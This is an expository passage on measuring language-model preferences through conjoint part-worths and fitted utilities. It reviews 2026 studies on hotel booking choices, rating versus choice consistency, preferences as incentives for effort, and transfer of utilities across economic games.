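A change in the surrounding text can change part-worths much more than adding a third option does. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked language models to book hotel rooms for a user. The rooms varied in seven attributes, with five prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers split the 480 possible rooms into 240 pairs. They fitted a logit to the answers and, much as Kireyev did, divided each coefficient by the size of the price coefficient to get an implied price. They could do this for three large models, but several smaller ones mostly picked the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices. The table shows the models' implied prices in Hong Kong dollars when the prompt contained no information about the user, next to those from an earlier human study that used the same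 attributes.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued club access and free cancellation more than people did, and the view less. Swapping the two rooms in every pair preserved most of the large differences but changed some of the smaller values substantially. Llama's price for the view fell to 193, and GPT-4o's rose to 365.

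The implied price of club access fell by almost half in all three models when its description left out breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. A longer description of the view, mentioning celebrities' boats and sunsets over the water, nearly doubled the view's implied price for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A part-worth therefore applies to a level as worded in the experiment, so an analyst who fits part-worths to plain descriptions can't safely apply them to hotels' advertising copy.

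Information about the user had the largest effects. This is what happened to the implied price of club access:

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Student travelling as cheaply as possible | −190 | 160 | no estimate |
| The same student, with three cheap past choices | 181 | 243 | no estimate |
| Business traveller whose company pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |

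The last figure, HK$92,562, is far outside the tested range. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the choices can show at most that club access outweighed that difference, not that Gemini would spend the full amount on it. The implied price is so high because the calculation divides by the price coefficient, which was small because price hardly affected Gemini's choices when the company was paying. Even two of Llama's values without user information lie beyond the tested range.

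Gemini always picked the cheaper room for the student, so the data were separated and the logit had no finite coefficients. The other two models picked the cheaper room in more than 95% of pairs. When the prompt included the business traveller and three expensive past choices, Gemini's price coefficient turned positive, as though a higher price were itself an advantage. These results show that part-worths from a prompt without a user would badly mispredict choices made for the student or the business traveller. They don't show how accurate the predictions were under any one prompt, because Reusens and colleagues fitted the logit to all the answers and kept none for testing.

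An experimenter can treat the user's profile as an attribute of the situation, shared by both options, and estimate how it interacts with the options' attributes. With one two-level profile and the seven hotel attributes, this doubles the number of coefficients. Smaller cues may also matter. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* reports that hints that shifted people's choices only slightly had larger effects on language models, so the suite's prompts should closely resemble the real ones.

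### Ratings, choices and free answers

A model can also rank the same options differently when the form of the question changes. *LLMs Choose the Safer Gamble Yet Price the Riskier One* describes an experiment with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its illustrative example, a model advises a firm to call a customer with an 80% chance of a $300 job before one with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. But when asked what each lead is worth, the model prices the second higher. Part-worths fitted to such choices would wrongly predict which option the model prices higher.

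*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of answer on 5,144 situations, such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. It tested 35 configurations of open models (each a model with fixed settings). Each model rated listed responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own response without seeing the list.

The ratings predicted the choices moderately well. Among the 17 configurations with usable data, the typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. All 17 did so more often than chance, and ten passed every check that Chetvergov and colleagues set for a reliable result across four sets of situations.

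Ratings and choices agreed less with free answers than with each other. Chetvergov and colleagues used other models to score how strongly the responses expressed ten basic values, such as security and achievement, and ranked the values for each configuration. The rankings from ratings and choices typically correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.50 for choices and free answers and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The scoring may explain some of this drop, because many free answers received no usable value scores. No configuration met the standard for claiming that ratings and free answers expressed the same values.

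They also offered each model a choice between its own earlier answer and the listed responses. They scored a comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the listed response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score among the 17 configurations that met the reporting criteria was 0.79, so the median configuration chose its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons. This is a serious problem for forecasting open tasks, because an agent that can devise its own option will often prefer it, even if the part-worths rank the listed options perfectly. To score that option, the analyst would have to describe it by the tested attributes, which isn't possible until the agent has produced it.

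### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A stronger assumption is that a model will work harder for an outcome it chooses more often. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven language models. As in *Utility Engineering*, the researchers fitted a separate utility to each outcome on four lists. The outcomes were policies or numbers of lives saved among particular religions, nationalities or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices between listed outcomes.

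Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's work won. In one version of each task, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing either outcome.

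| What differed between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first version | Clear advantage for the first version, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort or none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be far below the accuracy of the fitted utilities on choices. The second row rules out both the explanation that the models were already writing as well as they could and the explanation that the judges couldn't tell good work from better work. The models did respond to some promised outcomes. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat the version with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time.

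Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. This result fits the narrow meaning of utility as a number that predicts choices. Their writing tasks offered no choice between outcomes, and the fitted numbers did not measure effort. Similarly, a suite for the file-moving agent may predict which transfer method the agent selects, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to work more carefully when the user has approved the transfer.

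### From one game to another

Fitting utilities to a model's conduct in one task can predict its conduct in a related one. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games with a scripted partner:

- In a public goods game, each token that a player contributes costs that player money but increases the two players' total earnings.
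- In a collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little between them.
- In a common-pool game, the players draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust.

Each game also had an effect on the environment. Abels and colleagues described every outcome by the same features and gave it the utility

U = m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + e × E

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is the environmental result. The weights m, q and e measure the importance of money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. A player might contribute little because it cares little about the partner, or because it doesn't think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore also estimated how far ahead the models planned, how consistently they chose, and how often they repeated their last action.

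The models also completed 15 separate tests of such preferences, for example by dividing tokens between themselves and someone else. Ten of the tests were established, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five. Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their own and the other person's earnings about equal weight in the tests. In every game, however, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. Utilities fitted to the tests also predicted that the models would earn less in the games than they did, even in the last round, when there were no future rounds to plan for.

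Transfer between games worked better. Abels and colleagues instructed the models to follow 23 sets of priorities, fitted utilities and decision habits in one game, and used them to predict choices in another without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner given the instructed priorities. The transferred predictions usually matched or exceeded the planner's accuracy, and always gave the observed choices a higher probability. The planner is easy to beat on the second measure because it treats almost any unexpected action as impossible.

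Some of this success may also come from the instructions. An instruction to protect the environment favors similar choices in both games, so transfer could be weaker between tasks without such a prompt. Even the same instruction did not always produce the same weight. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. The games also had the same outcome features, and the partner's strategy was known in advance.

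For the file-moving agent, the nearest equivalent is to estimate some of the part-worths from transfers it carries out in a test environment, then predict what it does in a different kind of transfer. If those predictions fail while predictions for listed pairs succeed, asking the agent about more listed pairs won't fix the failures.
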